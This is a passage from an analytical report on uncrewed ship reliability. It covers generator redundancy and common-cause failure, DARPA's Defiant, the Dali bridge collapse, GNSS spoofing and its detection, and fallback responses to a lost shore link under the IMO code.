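About three in ten voyages would therefore end like the Mayflower's first. With two generators, either of which can power the boat alone, the boat loses all power only if both fail. If their failures are independent, the probability of that is about 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.09, so the boat gets through with a probability of about 0.91.

Now suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from causes that stop both at once, such as contaminated fuel in a shared tank. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. The boat must avoid the shared cause for the whole voyage, and at least one generator must also escape its own separate faults:

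exp(−0.036) × [1 − (1 − exp(−0.324))²] ≈ 0.965 × 0.923 ≈ 0.89.

The small drop from 0.91 to 0.89 becomes important when the designer adds more generators, hoping to make a blackout very rare.

| Generators aboard (one is enough) | Chance of losing all power if failures are independent | Chance if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.6% |
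| 4 | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Unlimited | Approaches 0 | Approaches 3.5% |

If generators fail independently, each extra one cuts the risk that they all fail by about 70 per cent. But if a shared cause such as contaminated fuel can stop them all, that risk never falls below 3.5 per cent, however many generators the boat carries. With four generators, the true risk is about five times what a designer who assumed independence would calculate. Shared causes are hard to measure because they may appear only once in many voyages, which makes it tempting to leave them out.

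The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much an engineer would help. On a boat with two independent generators, there is about an even chance that at least one will fail during the 30 days. If nobody is aboard to repair it, the other must last until port. If somebody aboard could always repair a generator within 24 hours, the chance of both being down at once would fall from about 9 per cent to a little under 1 per cent. Carrying two more generators instead would reduce the risk of losing all power by about as much. An engineer might also clean the fuel system or bypass a bad valve, which extra generators cannot do.

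Real machinery is less regular than this. New parts and worn ones fail more often than those in between, and a storm strains everything on board together, so bad weather can cause several failures at once. Software may be the hardest case. A second computer protects the boat from a burnt-out circuit board, but if both computers run the same program, they will make the same mistake when they receive the same data. Designers can use different programs, separate fuel tanks and generators from different makers, but this leaves more kinds of equipment to test and maintain. Spare machinery would not have prevented the June accident in California, because the stray command that started the towed boat's engine could have started a second one too.

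### Defiant, a ship designed to wear out slowly

The most ambitious attempt to do without an engineer on board is USX-1 Defiant, a ship about 55 metres long that weighs 240 tonnes unloaded. The American defence research agency DARPA commissioned it under its No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) programme, and the contractor Serco designed it. It has no bunks, galley or passageways. With nobody aboard to maintain the machinery, reliability becomes "the new hardest problem", according to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a log of the ship's progress.

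DARPA's approach, which it calls graceful degradation, is to give the ship enough spare machinery to keep doing its job as equipment fails and goes unrepaired. *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022) describes a design with several power sources spread around the ship, large batteries and propulsion units in pods. After a year at sea, the ship should still meet all its requirements at 15 knots or more. Yards that normally service yachts can then replace the failed modules.

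The software has to detect what has broken. Earlier autonomous ships had a program that did the captain's work, and Defiant is meant to have a second one that does the work of the chief engineer. In Marine Link's *NOMARS Puts New Officers in Charge* (2024), Greg Avicola, who manages the programme, gives the example of a rudder that no longer moves as it should. The engineering program would work out how the ship now handles and pass this to the navigating program, which could then steer more accurately. On a crewed ship, the engine room and the bridge share this information by telephone. It is a good idea, but it works only if the engineering program diagnoses the fault correctly. If it failed to detect that the rudder was sluggish, the navigating program would begin its turns too late.

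DARPA wanted a ship that could spend a year at sea with nobody aboard and be available for 90 per cent of that time, Serco's Ryan Maatta explained in TWZ's *Defiant Drone Ship Gets Closer To Months-Long DARPA At Sea Demonstration* (2025). Maatta said that the design had met the requirements, but the ship had not yet begun its sea trials. A generator like the one in the calculation above would have about a 1 per cent chance of lasting a year. If the ship depended on one unrepairable machine, that machine would need to run for an average of about 41,000 hours, or more than four and a half years, before failing to be available for 90 per cent of the year. With generators of the original quality, it would take 183 independent units to have a 90 per cent chance that at least one was still running at the end of the year. A ship that spends a year at sea therefore needs much more reliable parts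 as well as more spares.

The trials so far have been much shorter. According to DARPA's log, Defiant left the coast of Washington State on 4 September 2025 and reached Port Hueneme in California five days later, after travelling more than 1,100 nautical miles. There it took on water through a refuelling system with nobody aboard to handle the hose, reached nearly 20 knots, and docked and undocked several times using its own navigation system. It then sailed another 1,000 nautical miles and arrived in Long Beach at the end of the month.

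These are real achievements, especially the refuelling, because a ship that must come into port for fuel cannot stay out for a year. But they are weak evidence of endurance, because even the generator in the calculation, which would almost certainly fail within a year, would have a 94 per cent chance of surviving a five-day passage. DARPA's log does not include a count of the equipment that failed on the way. According to the log, engineers spent the winter making changes "to improve reliability and robustness", which suggests that the autumn voyages had exposed weaknesses, or at least that the team was not yet ready to send the ship out for months.

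Defiant returned to the water in February 2026, and in late March it was in final acceptance trials of new navigation and machinery-control software. It was still in sea trials in May, according to Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform for KARNO Core Sea* (2026). The published results do not include the three-month demonstration that DARPA planned in 2022.

Other uncrewed vessels have stayed out longer than five days. Marine Link's *MARTAC T38 USV Completes 8-Day Autonomous Mission Offshore* describes a 38-foot boat that spent eight days off California without an escort. For two of those days, some 400 nautical miles from the coast, its operators ran it on one engine at a time, and it held its position and kept collecting data. This was useful practice for operating after an engine failure, but the resting engine was healthy and could presumably have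 restarted if the other had failed. In ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026), the defence company Leidos reports 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation across its vessels and software over more than a decade. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that total without knowing how many breakdowns occurred in those hours or how often somebody came aboard to fix something.

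The Navy's research office has chosen Defiant as a candidate for testing four 200-kilowatt generators made by Hyliion. They could sit in different parts of the hull, which would make a single fire or flood less likely to disable all four, though they would all have the same design and burn the same fuel. The benefit also depends on how many generators the ship needs at once. If it needs two of the four, it has a 91 per cent chance of keeping enough power for 30 days at the failure rate used above, the same as a boat that carries two and needs one.

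In November 2026 the boatbuilder Arc announced that it would supply Defiant's power management and electrical systems. Seapower's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), a company release, describes a network that monitors itself and recovers from faults without human help. Operators can also start it remotely, which used to require a technician on site. The release gives the ship's endurance as up to 90 days, while DARPA's original goal was a year. If all the generators feed the ship through this one network, a fault in it could cut them all off while they were still running. The 2025 voyages took place before Arc's system was installed, so they can't be used to estimate how often that might happen.

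## The loss of power on the Dali, and what its crew did

A fault between working generators and the equipment they supply had already led to disaster on a fully crewed ship. Early on 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali was leaving Baltimore for Sri Lanka with 21 crew and two pilots aboard. It lost power twice in about two minutes, struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge and brought down the main spans. Six of the seven road workers on the bridge died. The final report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), reconstructs the accident almost second by second, so it shows unusually precisely how much a crew can do in four minutes.

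### From blackout to impact in 249 seconds

The Dali was 300 metres long and displaced about 112,000 tonnes. When its lights went out, it was heading down a straight channel at 8.9 knots, with its bow about 975 metres from the bridge. Its two tugs had left about 17 minutes earlier, as was usual in Baltimore.

| Time | Seconds since first blackout | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 01:25:00 | 0 | Low-voltage power fails; the steering pumps and engine cooling pumps stop |
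| 01:25:08 | 8 | The main engine shuts down automatically |
| 01:25:58 | 58 | The electrician restores low-voltage power by hand; two of three steering pumps restart |
| 01:25:59 | 59 | The senior pilot phones the pilots' dispatcher to have the bridge closed |
| 01:26:10 | 70 | The emergency generator connects and powers the third steering pump |
| 01:26:12 | 72 | The pilot orders 20 degrees of port (left) rudder |
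| 01:26:38 | 98 | The pilot calls for a tug by radio |
| 01:26:44 | 104 | The dispatcher phones the duty officer of the bridge authority |
| 01:27:02 | 122 | The pilot orders the port anchor dropped, about 460 metres from the bridge |
| 01:27:04 | 124 | Second blackout: high-voltage and low-voltage power both fail |
| 01:27:07 | 127 | A standby generator restores high-voltage power |
| 01:27:23 | 143 | The pilot orders the rudder hard to port |
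| 01:27:36 | 156 | The electrician restores low-voltage power again |
| 01:27:46 | 166 | The pilot orders full power on the bow thruster, which is not running |
| 01:27:53 | 173 | The duty officer tells police at the bridge to stop traffic |
| 01:27:56 | 176 | The third engineer restarts a fuel pump |
| 01:28:21 | 201 | Police block the road in both directions |
| 01:28:59 | 239 | The ship's recorder picks up the sound of the anchor chain running out |
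| 01:29:09 | 249 | The Dali hits the pier at 6.4 knots |
| 01:29:22 | 262 | The pier collapses |

The rudder was amidships when the power failed, and at first the ship held its course. As it passed the mouth of a side channel, the deeper water on its right probably unbalanced the pressure on the hull and pushed the bow towards the pier, which stood only 60 metres outside the main channel.

### A loose wire and the wrong pump

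The Dali's generators fed a high-voltage network. A transformer connected it to a low-voltage network, which ran the lights, two of the steering pumps and many of the pumps the engines needed. The transformer drew its power through a breaker, a switch that opened if anything interrupted its control circuit. A label sleeve sat too far over the end of one signal wire in that circuit, so the wire had never gone fully into its terminal. When the wire lost contact, the breaker opened and the low-voltage network lost power, although both generators were still running.

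Eight seconds later, a safety feature in the control system shut down the main engine because its cooling pumps had lost power and the water pressure had fallen. Someone on the bridge could have cancelled the shutdown by pressing a button within six seconds of the alarm, and the engine would have kept running at about the same speed. The Board considered this unrealistic in the dark with so many alarms sounding. The shutdown was required by the classification society the first owner originally chose, not by the engine's designer. The owner later switched to a society that did not require it, but the shutdown remained in a form that the crew could cancel.

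The second blackout came from a loss of fuel supply. Both running generators depended on one flushing pump, meant for cleaning out fuel pipes, so this was a common-cause failure of the kind described earlier. Unlike the proper fuel pumps, the flushing pump had no spare and did not restart by itself when power returned. Someone had to restart it by hand two decks below the engine control room. Before anyone could do so, the generators slowed for lack of fuel. The power management system started a third generator but disconnected the first two before the third was ready. High-voltage power returned within three seconds, but low-voltage power stayed off until the electrician closed another set of breakers.

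The crew had run into the fuel problem in port the day before. A crew member closed an exhaust damper by mistake and stalled the only generator in use. A standby generator took over but failed after about five minutes because nobody had yet restarted the flushing pump. While restoring power, the electrician took the routine step of switching to the ship's other transformer, which had been out of use for at least seven months. Its breaker was the one with the loose wire. The Dali sailed that night with the loose wire in the circuit and the flushing pump still supplying fuel to the generators.

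### What people did, and what could have replaced them

The Board judged that the crew and pilots acted promptly, but that their efforts to turn the ship were ineffective because the engine stopped so close to the bridge. It did not examine whether software or a remote operator could have taken their place, so the comparison that follows is this report's own analysis.

**Restoring power.** The electrician took 58 seconds to find and close the right breakers, which the Board considered timely. The Dali's automatic system would have switched to the other transformer in about 10 seconds, but the breakers were in manual mode. Neither the ship's manager nor its builder had a rule about which mode to use. A remote operator could also have closed the breakers if the data link and control computers had battery power. An automatic system or a remote operator would need information about why the breaker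 had opened, because reconnecting a circuit with a real short in it could start a fire.

Nobody cancelled the engine shutdown. Software could easily have done so, but only if somebody had decided beforehand that keeping the ship moving in a narrow channel was worth risking the engine. The people on the bridge had six seconds to cancel it, and a remote operator would have had less because of the delay on the link.

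Nobody managed to restart the engine. The cooling pumps were set to start 45 seconds after low-voltage power returned, so the earliest possible restart was at about 01:26:43. The second blackout came 21 seconds later and would probably have stopped the engine again. With automatic transformer switching and the proper fuel pumps in use, the engine might have restarted at about 01:25:55, more than three minutes before the impact. Software, or a remote operator with access to the engine controls, could have started it as soon as the pumps were ready. The Board did not calculate whether the ship would then have missed the pier.

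**Restarting the fuel pump.** The third engineer restarted the flushing pump 52 seconds after the second blackout began. The proper fuel pumps had automatic restart, which is a standard function, but the flushing pump did not. A remote operator could not have restarted it, because its restart controls were beside the pump. An uncrewed ship would need remote controls as well as automatic restart.

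Just after the first blackout, the second mate and the helmsman told the pilot that the ship still had steering, but none of the three steering pumps had power. Software could have detected the mistake by comparing the ordered rudder angle with the actual one, if the rudder sensor had a battery. A remote operator would need the same sensor reading. Once the pumps were running, either the software or a remote operator could have given the later rudder orders. Those orders had little effect because the propeller was not pushing water past the rudder.

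**Warning people ashore.** The pilot's call lasted about seven seconds and probably saved more lives than anything else done on board. Closing the road in response took 142 seconds, which left 48 seconds to spare. Police were already at both ends of the bridge because of the roadworks. The warning never reached the workers. An officer intended to drive out to them once a colleague arrived to take over. The Board found that the workers might have had time to drive to a part of the bridge that stayed up if somebody had alerted them when the police got their orders.

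A remote operator could make such a call at least as well as a pilot if they had the right number and somebody else was dealing with the machinery. An automatic message would be faster if it went straight to warning lights and barriers on the bridge, but it would have to be reliable. Ships made 3,775 passages between the main piers in 2023, so a false alarm on 1 per cent of them would have closed the road about 38 times. The trainee pilot's radio warning to nearby ships would be easier to automate, since a false warning would do less harm.

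A crew, a remote operator or a program can call a tug, but the nearest one to answer the Dali's call was 16 minutes away. Stopping the ship before the bridge would have taken a steady force of roughly 120 tonnes, a little less than the combined rated pull of the two tugs that had already left it. Water resistance would have supplied part of that force, and a smaller force might have turned the ship enough to miss the pier. A remote operator or a planning program could have helped only by arranging, before the ship sailed, for a suitable tug to stay with it.

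**Dropping the anchor.** The bosun could not open the anchor brake at the first attempt, and the chain ran out only about ten seconds before the impact. The Board found that even releasing the anchor as soon as the pilot ordered it would probably have been too late. If the brake had had a powered release with its own energy supply, software or a remote operator could have dropped the anchor almost two minutes before that order, and the bosun would not have had to work beside a fast-running chain. It is uncertain whether the anchor would have held at nearly 9 knots. A gas pipeline also lay buried beside the bridge, so an automatic release would need to check the chart and compare the risk of breaking the pipeline with the risk of a collision.

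The Dali's bow thruster, a small propeller that pushes the bow sideways, had not restarted after the first blackout. It was also ineffective above 5 knots, and the ship was moving at 7.5. Software could have ruled it out immediately and left the officers more attention for other tasks. A remote operator would need to see both facts on screen, not just a button marked "bow thruster".

### What the 2026 code would have asked for

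The code's chapters on machinery, anchoring and fire deal with the same weaknesses, although the code did not exist when the Dali sailed and a conventional ship like the Dali would not need a certificate under it.

Under chapter 24 of the International Maritime Organization's code, a ship should have enough power for its autonomous and remote functions in normal operation, fallback states and emergencies. It should also detect electrical faults and cope with a lost link. The Dali's emergency generator could run one steering pump, the radios and the navigation equipment, but not the pumps the main engine needed. An uncrewed ship whose fallback state involved moving away from traffic would need a larger emergency supply or a separate means of propulsion.

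The chapter sets no time limit of its own for restoring power. It says essential systems should "remain operational" in an emergency, which could mean without interruption, or could allow the 45 seconds that existing international rules give an emergency generator to start. A ship moving at 8.9 knots covers about 206 metres in that time. Batteries could keep steering and control computers running until the generator starts, and designers of uncrewed ships would be wise to install them whichever reading a flag state prefers.

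Chapter 23 states more directly that anchors should be capable of automatic or remote release during fallback states and emergencies. The Dali's hand-operated brake would not have met this requirement. Emergency towing gear should also work remotely or automatically if it cannot be deployed quickly another way. This matters when a tug reaches a ship with nobody on deck to take a line. The chapter does not specify how fast an anchor must release or at what ship's speed it must still work.

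Under chapter 20, if a fire is in a compartment directly linked to control of the ship, the ship should either remain under control or enter a fallback state. A fire confined to any other single compartment should cause neither a loss of control nor a fallback. The Dali had no fire, but one in its low-voltage switchboard could have had the same effect as the loose wire and left the electrician no breaker to close. The ship would have had one steering pump and no main engine. A designer would have to show that it could still reach a safe fallback state, which is plausible in open water but very hard in a channel.

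The code also calls for separate means of detecting a fire and confirming it, because there may be no one aboard who can open a door and look. Remote operators should be able to control the extinguishing systems and follow the fire's growth. This equipment can do some of a fire party's work, but its sensors and valves still need power from the ship.

### Automation as part of the cause

The accident also supports an argument against relying on automation. A control system stopped a working engine to protect it, and the ship lost its propulsion. The power management system disconnected two generators before their replacement was ready. The emergency generator took 70 seconds to connect instead of the permitted 45, probably because a switch did not register that an air damper had opened. The departure checklist recorded a test of that generator within the previous 12 hours, and the generator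 started in time when investigators tested it after the accident. An uncrewed ship would have many more such automatic sequences, and nobody aboard to work around one that stalled.

Shore staff at Synergy, the company that managed the Dali, had not caught the misuse of the flushing pump either. They could follow the ship's machinery data in real time and were in touch with the crew at least daily. In August 2023 a company inspector photographed the flushing pump's gauges showing pressure. In January 2024 the chief engineer at the time wrote, in an email copied to Synergy's technical manager, that the regular pumps were not in use. The technical manager later told investigators that he had not known about the practice. More data would have helped only if someone had asked why the flushing pump was running. The NTSB called the company's oversight inadequate.

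The crew kept using the pump because cleaning the regular fuel system would have taken several days. An uncrewed ship could not have relied on it for long, since the first interruption would have stopped the generators and nobody would have been aboard to restart the pump. But technicians who service such a ship in port will also be short of time, and they may leave a spare pump isolated or switch off a troublesome sensor. Anyone checking by hand would have struggled to find the loose wire among thousands of connections. The Board thought an infrared camera might have shown it as a warm spot, so regular inspection in port is a better safeguard than another alarm on a screen ashore.

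The Dali blackout supports automatic recovery more strongly than automatic protection of individual machines. The standby generator restored high-voltage power in three seconds, and the automatic transformer changeover, had it been switched on, would have been 48 seconds faster than the electrician. But the automatic engine shutdown protected one machine while putting the ship at greater risk. Designers can change that priority for narrow channels, and the Board recommended that Synergy remove the low-pressure shutdown from its ships with the same engine.

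## Ships that lose their position or their link to shore

The people on the Dali knew where they were and could reach help by phone and radio throughout the emergency. An uncrewed ship can lose its GNSS position and its data link at the same time, because its satellite data terminal may need a GNSS position or time signal to work.

Interference with GNSS takes two forms. Jamming blocks the satellite signals, so the ship's receiver cannot calculate a position. Spoofing sends the receiver false signals, so it calculates the wrong position. According to *Going dark*, by the law firm HFW, the error can range from a few nautical miles to thousands. A missing position usually sets off an alarm, but a false one a few miles out may look normal on the chart.

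Large ships also broadcast their position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). AIS takes the position from GNSS, so a ship with a wrong GNSS position sends the error to everyone nearby.

### Two accidents in 2025

Just after midnight on 17 June 2025, the tanker Front Eagle turned sharply to the right and collided with another tanker, Adalynn, about 24 nautical miles off the United Arab Emirates. Front Eagle was carrying about two million barrels of crude oil. Both ships caught fire. The coastguard evacuated Adalynn's 24 crew, and there were no reports of injuries or spilled oil.

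Interference had been widespread since Iran and Israel began firing missiles at each other a few days earlier. *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision*, an analysis by the ship-tracking company Windward, estimates that about 1,000 vessels were affected between 12 and 15 June. As the title indicates, Front Eagle was one of the ships with false positions.

Whether this contributed to the collision is disputed. According to Marine Link's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025), the UAE's energy ministry thought, based on preliminary information, that one of the ships had probably misjudged its navigation. Front Eagle's operator, Frontline, called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict, and DW reports that the security firm Ambrey also found no security cause. These statements rule out an attack more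 clearly than they rule out a false position on a ship's screen. A year later, HFW wrote that spoofing played no part, but did not give its evidence. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* says that interference "unquestionably played a role", but that nobody has determined how large a role.

The ministry's explanation is more plausible. Radar measures another ship's distance and direction directly, so two crews with false positions can still see that they are about to collide. Inside GNSS suggests that interference could matter in another way, because many autopilots use GNSS to follow a route and a false position could make them turn. It offers no evidence that this happened on Front Eagle, but the risk is relevant to autonomous ships, which may steer in much the same way with nobody on the bridge to notice an odd turn.

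The case for interference is stronger in the grounding of MSC Antonia, a 278-metre container ship that ran aground near Eliza Shoals on 10 May 2025 on its way to Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the ship's AIS position had been making large jumps, once to a place about 80 kilometres inland. Schuler's *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership’s Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (2025) reports that Windward considered spoofing the likely cause. Two days later, Steve Bomgardner of Pole Star Global, another tracking company, concluded more firmly that false signals had given the crew inaccurate positions. HFW adds that the ship had appeared to be farther south than it was. That kind of error is more dangerous than a jump inland because an officer might believe it.

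These conclusions seem to rest mainly on AIS data, which record what the ship transmitted but don't show what the officers were looking at or whether they checked the position by radar. The shipping company MSC has not publicly confirmed spoofing as the cause, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. Interference was probably the cause, but it is not known why the crew did not catch the error.

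### The Gulf in 2026

Interference increased sharply after the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Windward counted nearly 1,100 affected ships within 24 hours and more than 1,650 on 7 March. During the 2025 conflict, it had counted an average of 972 ships a day from 15 to 18 June. In *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat*, Windward estimates 978,000 jamming events worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 98 per cent of them in the Gulf, though a single ship can presumably account for many events.

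In May, false positions placed about 120 ships in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, where they appeared to travel at nearly 50 knots without making any progress, according to Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026).

Gulf News' *Strait of Hormuz crisis* reports that Windward's daily count had fallen to 293 ships in the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman by 21 October. This is weak evidence that the interference had eased, because there were far fewer ships to count. About a dozen ships or fewer were passing through the strait with AIS switched on, compared with a normal 138 transits a day. Crews also had a reason to switch AIS off, since a naval information centre had warned that ships using it might be easier targets. Software that relies on AIS in such waters would put some ships in the wrong place and miss others.

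Interference sometimes affects ships that are not its intended targets. An expert quoted by Lloyd's List attributes it partly to neighbouring countries' defences against drones. It also occurs outside war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an incident on 29 January 2026 involving seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach.

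Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has urged ships to make sure they can navigate without GPS, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). For a crew, this means practising with paper charts and a compass, while an uncrewed ship needs instruments and software that can do the same work.

### How a ship can detect a false position

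The simplest check is whether a position is possible. A cargo ship cannot be inland or travel at 50 knots, so software can reject most of the false positions seen near Abu Dhabi without any other instrument. It can also reject a sudden jump of several miles. A false position that stays in the water and moves at a sensible speed will pass these tests, so the ship also needs a second position estimate that does not depend on GNSS.

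The oldest method is dead reckoning, which starts from the last reliable position and adds the ship's speed and heading over time. Its weakness is that small errors accumulate. Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots, with the coast to the east. Its speed log may be wrong by 2 per cent and its compass by one degree, and there may be a current of up to half a knot that nobody has measured. These figures are illustrative. In each hour, the errors are:

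- speed: 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 nautical miles along the course
- heading: 12 × sin 1° ≈ 0.21 nautical miles to one side
- current: up to 0.50 nautical miles in any direction.

The speed and heading errors are at right angles, so together they come to √(0.24² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.32 miles. If the current pushes in the same direction as this combined error, the total error grows by 0.82 miles for every hour since the last reliable position, and the ship could be anywhere in a circle with that total as its radius.

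| Time since last reliable position | Distance sailed (nautical miles) | Possible error (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 | 0.14 |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 0.41 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 0.82 |
| 3 hours | 36 | 2.5 |
| 6 hours | 72 | 4.9 |
| 12 hours | 144 | 9.8 |

After about two and a half hours, dead reckoning alone can no longer guarantee that a ship is clear of a shoal two miles from its route. HFW mentions a ship that lost its GPS signal and ended up 40 nautical miles from its planned route. At the rate in the table, ordinary dead-reckoning error would take two days to grow that large, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

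Suppose that after one hour GNSS places the ship three miles west of its dead-reckoning position. Dead reckoning could be off by only 0.82 miles, so something other than the log, compass and current must be wrong. The software should raise an alert and stop steering by GNSS. If it continued, it would turn east to get back on course and bring the ship three miles closer to the coast. A difference of half a mile would not prove a fault, because dead reckoning could be off by that much.

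Radar can show which position is wrong if land is within range. Suppose a headland lies six miles east of the dead-reckoning position and nine miles from the GNSS position. If the radar measures 6.2 miles, GNSS is wrong. One distance is enough to reveal the error, but the ship needs a second distance or a bearing to fix its position. If each radar position is accurate to 0.1 miles and the ship takes one every 15 minutes, the possible error never exceeds about 0.3 miles. Radar works less well on a low, sandy coast, which may return a faint echo or one from well behind the beach.

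Cameras can take bearings on lighthouses and other landmarks in clear weather. The compass used for these bearings must not depend on GNSS, as some modern compasses do for their heading. An autonomous captain can also compare the depth from an echo sounder with the chart, after allowing for the tide. This is useful where the seabed slopes steeply, but much less so over a flat bottom, where thousands of positions have the same depth.

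An inertial navigation system calculates a ship's movement from measured acceleration and rotation. Unlike a speed log, it can register the effect of a current, but its errors also grow over time. Over short periods, a constant acceleration error *a* produces a position error of about ½*at*². An error of a thousandth of a metre per second squared gives a position error of 1.8 metres after one minute and roughly 180 metres after ten. Many systems use GNSS to correct this drift, so a false GNSS position can gradually corrupt the inertial estimate that is supposed to help detect it. Designers should keep at least one inertial estimate that GNSS does not correct.

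Another possible backup uses signals from low-orbit communications satellites. These are stronger and therefore harder to jam, according to a webinar summary from the shipping association BIMCO. But if an uncrewed ship also uses those satellites for its data link, a network failure would disable both the backup and the link.

The same comparisons help to detect ships that do not exist. Slides by the tanker owners' association INTERTANKO describe a false AIS ship that moved like a real one and forced a tanker into Iranian waters to avoid it. It had no radar echo, and nobody could see it through binoculars. Software needs a rule for contacts that appear only on AIS. If it turned away from every AIS contact, a false one would push the ship off its route, but if it ignored every contact without a radar echo, the ship might hit a small boat that radar had missed. Slowing down while the cameras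 search is usually the safest compromise.

Courts already expect crews to make these checks. The law firm HFW explains that under COLREG, crews should not make assumptions based on "scanty information", and that Britain's Supreme Court held in 2021 that AIS cannot fully replace looking out, taking compass bearings and using radar. HFW concludes that a ship's owner could not expect to reduce liability for a collision by blaming interference. An owner whose software had steered by GNSS and AIS alone would probably be in an equally weak position.

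### What to do when the link fails

A ship that knows where it is can still lose contact with shore. Its designers must first decide how long it should wait before reacting. If it enters a fallback state at every brief loss of signal, it may repeatedly stop in the path of other ships, but a five-minute wait at 14 knots takes it about 1.2 nautical miles with nobody able to intervene. A short wait suits a harbour approach, and a much longer one may be acceptable in mid-ocean.

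After that there are five main choices, and each is dangerous somewhere.

| Response | Suitable conditions | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and hold position | Open water with little traffic and moderate weather | Blocking a shipping lane; drifting in a strong current; running out of fuel |
| Continue on the approved route | Open sea, with all onboard systems working | Reaching port or dense traffic with no human help available |
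| Turn back | The link worked well in the area just left | Turning across following traffic; sailing back into bad weather |
| Anchor | Shallow, sheltered water with a firm seabed | Water too deep; pipelines and cables; an anchor that drags in a storm |
| Go to a refuge | A nearby anchorage that the master approved before departure | A narrow or crowded entrance; a port that does not expect the ship |

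Stopping seems the most cautious choice. After GPS failures in October 2025, the Qatari authorities ordered all vessels in their waters to halt navigation, and let commercial ships resume two days later. That order was reasonable because it applied to every ship, whereas one ship's decision to stop applies only to itself.

When the link fails, continuing the voyage is often safer at first because the software was already steering and can keep doing so. However, nobody will answer if another ship calls by radio, since the remote operator needs the link to use the ship's radio. Turning back may restore the link if the ship has just left an area with good coverage, but it won't help if a broken antenna caused the failure. Anchoring saves fuel, though someone or something must still check that the anchor is holding.

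A sensible plan would vary the ship's response with its location and the length of the outage. A coastal ship might continue for ten minutes, slow down, and then head for an approved anchorage if the link had not returned within an hour. Near the harbour entrance, it might stop almost immediately.

A false position makes most of these choices worse. If a ship uses GNSS to hold position and its displayed position drifts east at one knot, its thrusters will push it west at one knot. After three hours it will be three nautical miles away, although its screen shows that it has not moved. Continuing, turning back and going to a refuge all require steering to a place the ship may not be able to find. An anchor will still hold the ship once it grips the seabed, but anchoring safely requires knowing that the water is shallow enough and that no pipeline lies underneath.

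A remote operator could have asked a coastal radar station for the ship's true position, but the lost link removes that option. A false position also makes the ship harder to recover. ProMare found the Mayflower in 2021 by going to the position it was transmitting, which would not have worked if that position had been wrong by 20 miles. A ship that loses both its position and its link should therefore have a fallback that relies on radar, compass and depth. In open water, this could be as simple as heading slowly away from the coast while keeping clear of traffic.

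### What the code requires

Under chapter 17 of IMO's code, the ship and the centre should keep their connection at full capacity after any single failure, which in practice requires at least two separate routes. If capacity falls for other reasons, the most important data should go first, in an order the designers have already set. The requirements for the link should reflect each phase of the voyage. The ship should enter a fallback state "when necessary", so a lost link does not automatically require one. A ship may continue if its approved envelope includes sailing without contact.

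Paragraph 12.4.3 covers a security breach at the remote operations centre, when the safest response is to cut the link even if it is working perfectly. There must be a separate way to cut off the centre's communications and control. Once this is done, the ship enters a fallback state until it has a secure connection to a secure centre, unless another control location, possibly on board, can take over. The compromised centre may reconnect only after someone has confirmed that it is secure.

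Under paragraph 12.6, a ship that loses communication after a security incident should enter a fallback state and be able to stay in it until secure communication and control return. That wait has no upper limit. Interference in the Gulf has continued for months, and no ship can hold its position under power for that long without refuelling. In a long outage, a fallback state that ends at anchor or in a refuge is easier to sustain than one that depends on the engine.

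The ship may also be unable to tell whether an ordinary fault or an attack on the centre has cut the link. This matters because after an attack the ship must not act on the first command it receives. Designers can remove the need to tell the two apart by requiring every centre to prove its identity again after any unexplained outage. This would not be enough if an intruder controlled the centre, so people would still have to check the centre itself.

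The code has no equivalent chapter on satellite positioning. Paragraph 7.9 comes closest, because it requires protection against foreseeable events that affect more than one system at once. After 2026, simultaneous interference with position and communications is foreseeable on a voyage through the Gulf. Under the code's first annex, the test plan should also consider incorrect and unexpected inputs. A flag state could therefore require a test in which the ship receives a plausible false position while its link to shore is switched off, although the code does not specify such a test.

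### The manufacturer's account of an eight-boat trial

Marine Link's *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026) contains the most detailed public description of boats operating without communications, provided by Saronic, the Corsair's manufacturer. In January 2026 the company ran eight Corsairs for about a week, more than 70 nautical miles offshore. Operators controlled the missions from a centre on land and from support craft at sea. Together the boats covered over 4,500 nautical miles, or about 560 each, and made more than 30 autonomous harbour transits.

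On some missions the team simulated a loss of communications. The boats had to intercept other vessels by day and by night, in varying sea conditions. Saronic also reports that Corsairs navigated safely during long runs "even in comms-disabled environments". It does not claim that all eight boats lost contact at once, or say how long the outages lasted.

If the account is accurate, the boats could do more than stop when they lost contact, which is an advantage in a busy or hostile area. One boat also held its position for five days, starting its engine only when needed, and Saronic says a boat could do this for more than 50 days. That would outlast many outages, provided the boat could reliably determine its position. A Corsair later carried out the June 2026 rescue off Oman, close to the waters with the worst interference, but it is unclear from public reports whether interference affected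 that mission.

The trial is weaker evidence about emergencies. Saronic paid for it and chose what to publish, and its staff could presumably end a simulated outage whenever they wanted. The company calls navigating without GPS "orders of magnitude harder" than navigating with it, but does not make clear whether the boats had to manage without GPS during the interceptions. It also does not report how many missions failed, how often humans intervened, or how far the boats' estimated positions had drifted by the time contact returned.

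## How long a person ashore needs to take over

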